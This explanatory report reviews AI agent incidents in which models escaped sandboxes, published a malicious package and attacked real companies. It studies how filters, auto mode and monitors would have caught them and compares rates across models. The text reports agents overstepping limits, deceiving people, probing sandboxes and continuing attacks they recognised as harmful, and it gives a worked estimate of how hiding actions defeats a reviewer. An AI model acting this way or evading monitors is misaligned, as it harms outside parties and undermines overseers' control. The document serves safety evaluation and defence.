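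OpenAI's automatic reviewer raises s, the share of able attempts that safeguards stop. When an agent tries to run a command that needs special permission, a second model checks the command and either blocks it or refers it to the user. OpenAI ran the reviewer on recordings from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the misuse filters the company ships with its models would have blocked all three of its main incidents. The filters triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, mostly because the instructions described a hacking exercise. That is a weak test, since a filter that blocks every hacking exercise will also block the ones that go wrong, so Anthropic also scored the models' actions without the instructions. Each filter still flagged more than 40%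 of the turns in every incident, and one flagged turn is enough to end a session. If a filter flagged 40% of turns at random, an agent would have a 0.6% chance of completing ten turns without being flagged.

Anthropic also tested auto mode, a filter in its coding tool that checks an agent's proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones. The agent then learns why and can try something else.

| Incident | Actions that auto mode would have blocked | What the model did after a block, in a few re-runs |
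|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 publishes a malicious package | 66% | It often tried a similar action and ran into another block. |
| Opus 4.7 attacks a real company | 55% | It generally stopped the attack but kept gathering information. |
| Research model breaks into a company it found by scanning | 7% | It rarely continued the attack. |

Anthropic concludes that auto mode would have stopped the incidents with Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 but might not have prevented the harm in the third, which involved a research model. Auto mode asks the user what to do after it blocks three actions in a row. If it blocked 66% of actions at random, this would happen after about seven actions on average. At 7%, it would take about 3,100 actions, and the research model's entire run lasted only about 1,330. The person asked still has to make the right decision, and in June OpenAI's staff saw an alarm and let the test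 continue.

The 7% may be so low because the research model's run looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which auto mode's instructions allow. Blocking all hacking is easier than distinguishing permitted attacks from forbidden ones, but it also stops legitimate work, such as Hugging Face's attempt to analyze the attack on its own servers.

Developers cannot leave these protections on during tests of hacking ability, because the filters would block the test itself, so such tests need other safeguards. Anthropic has built monitors that halt a run when a model probes its sandbox, and reports that they reliably catch the behavior seen in these incidents. But it built them after the incidents, when it knew what to look for. The results for the misuse filters and auto mode are better evidence, because Anthropic had not designed either for this kind of failure. One type of monitor would have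 missed one of the three incidents.

Both companies tested their own products, and there are few outside checks. The outside researchers at OpenAI did not assess its safeguards, and METR had published no findings about Anthropic's incidents by early December 2026. METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is separate and more limited. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing.

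### When nothing blocked the model

Resampling can also test a model's disposition, by showing whether it would have stopped without a filter. The research model stopped by itself when it recognized that its target was a real company. Anthropic restarted it from that point many times, letting it take up to ten more actions each time, and it stopped in only 5.5% of these re-runs. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one, and it always stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real.

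A 5.5% chance every ten actions would compound to about 43% over a hundred actions if each ten-action stretch were independent. Anthropic does not know whether the stretches are independent. A model that has justified continuing to itself may keep doing so indefinitely.

Giving the model a way to quit worked much better. Anthropic changed the instructions so that the model could end the task without penalty if its environment had broken. The model then quit every time within four turns of losing its original target. When Anthropic restarted it from a later point, where it was debating whether the internet it had reached was real, it quit within ten turns in 40% of re-runs. This probably matters for the January incident too, because the early version of Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task and a faulty setup prevented it.

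Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Anthropic restarted it just before it committed to publishing the malicious package and added evidence that the internet was real. This evidence raised the share of re-runs in which the model noted that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model acted outside its sandbox in about 45% of re-runs with or without it. It abandoned its original route only when the output included an explicit statement that the machine was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of re-runs.

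Reminders became less effective within a few turns. When the latest message told Mythos 5 to interact only with the systems named in its task, it stopped at once in 90% of re-runs. When the same message came three turns earlier, it stopped in 40%. Without the message, it never stopped. OpenAI's best result depended partly on standing instructions. If those lose their effect in the same way, they may protect a short task much better than one lasting a day.

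Opus 4.7 responded to evidence about permission more than to evidence that its target was real. It had already identified the target as real but acted as if it had permission. It acted against the company in 69% of unmodified re-runs, and in 67% when Anthropic added a record showing that the business had existed for years. A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden cut this to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were reading. An explicit prohibition in the user's message cut it to zero.

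*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI's own replays of the July incident in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The researchers edited the summary of earlier work that an agent periodically writes during a long job, adding up to 16 clarifications, for example that the project's maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 re-runs with 16 clarifications. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25.

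The model had the relevant knowledge. After about four clarifications, it usually answered, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. Five of the six other models in this comparison also attacked in situations where they gave that answer, though less consistently. Testing these models only by asking them questions would have badly misled a developer.

These replays may overstate how persistent the models are. Each one began after the agent had chosen its plan, and the count of continued attacks includes replays in which the model only prepared to attack.

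### Newer models in the same situations

Anthropic also had newer models continue the old transcripts from just before a harmful step and recorded what they did next. In Mythos 5's transcript, Claude Opus 5 declined to proceed every time and Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, compared with 23% for Mythos 5. In the research model's transcript, Mythos 5.1 declined about three times in four, but Opus 5 almost always went ahead. One response in a run that another model started is weak evidence of how a model would behave in its own run.

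Simulated copies avoid that problem. Anthropic built a hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as faking an identity, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. It also built ordinary programming tasks that a model could not finish without going outside its sandbox. AISI wrote 100 hacking scenarios, ran them with the misuse filters off, and counted how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

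| Model | Anthropic: severely harmful action | Anthropic: attempted sandbox escape | AISI: attempted delivery of malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% | not tested |
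| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | not tested | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | not tested | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not tested | not tested | 7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | not tested | not tested | 32% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved much better than Mythos 5 on all three measures. But they did worse than Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 on the first measure, so part of the improvement only reflects how unusually bad Mythos 5 was. The fall in attempted sandbox escapes looks more like a trend because it continued over several generations.

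Anthropic can partly explain why Mythos 5 was so bad. It had trained two versions, one of them with exercises that reward the model only for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic released the version trained without these exercises because staff found it much more usable and the alignment tests of the time showed only a small difference. It now calls this a mistake. When it later trained a copy of the model on a wider set of such exercises, the median score for biased reasoning fell from 4 to 2 on a ten-point scale. Training can therefore improve a model's disposition, but a developer can also weaken it by accident while making a product more pleasant to use.

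The absolute rates depend heavily on the setup. Opus 5 misbehaved in 31% of Anthropic's runs and 1% of AISI's. Anthropic counted more kinds of action as misbehavior, and the AI model that ran its simulation was trying to provoke it. A third Anthropic scenario copied parts of the attack on Hugging Face but made the break-ins so easy that the outcome depended only on the model's willingness. None of the eight released Claude models Anthropic tested, including Mythos 5, carried out the attack. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to cheat on tasks did so in 38% of runs. A developer who had tested Mythos 5 only in this scenario would have had no warning of the other results.

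Models that recognize a simulation can attack more freely or hold back, making these rates too high or too low. In Anthropic's hacking exercise, in every run with a severely harmful action, the model correctly wrote that something in the situation was fake. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of AISI's runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so its 32% rate may be too high.

The low rates of the newer Claude models may instead understate how often they would misbehave outside a test. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of AISI's runs, and the newer models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell whether those models had become better behaved or only better at spotting the test.

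### Would the results hold for a more able model?

When they held back in AISI's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and three of the Claude models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5) mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to open the accounts they needed. GPT-5.5's rate of 0% is therefore partly another case of an agent stuck at a form, and a more skilled model with the same disposition would probably have gone further.

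The attack rate for OpenAI's models rose with ability, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because practical obstacles faded. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) presents the institute's pre-release tests of the model. In the technical paper on those tests, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) report that the model often considered whether a target was in scope and attacked it anyway. The rate need not rise with ability, since Claude Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5 and attacked far less often, but the uncertainty about whether models recognised the tests applies to that comparison too.

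Greater ability could also make the filters less effective. Mythos 5 made only simple changes when auto mode blocked it, and Anthropic did not test enough to say how often such changes would succeed. The recorded agents at OpenAI had no automatic reviewer to hide from, because it was not running. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of dangerous actions when an agent isn't hiding them and 50% when it is. If an attack takes five dangerous actions, hiding them raises the chance that all five get past the reviewer from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32. With 700 agents trying once each, the expected number of undetected attacks rises from almost none to about 22.

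Reviewers can improve as well, because a developer can give the job to its newest model. Some safeguards do not have to judge an agent's intentions. AISI (2026) concluded from its own incident that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected, and it has since strengthened its isolation and monitoring. But isolation has to withstand more skilled attackers, and OpenAI's agents got through a sandbox that had stopped an earlier attempt.

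A more demanding replay would put the newest model in a sealed copy of one of these incidents, with all the commercial safeguards running, and tell it to finish the attack without triggering them. Scoring old recordings measures how well a filter recognizes agents that were not trying to avoid it. This test would measure how much of that protection remains against a more skilled agent that is trying to evade it.
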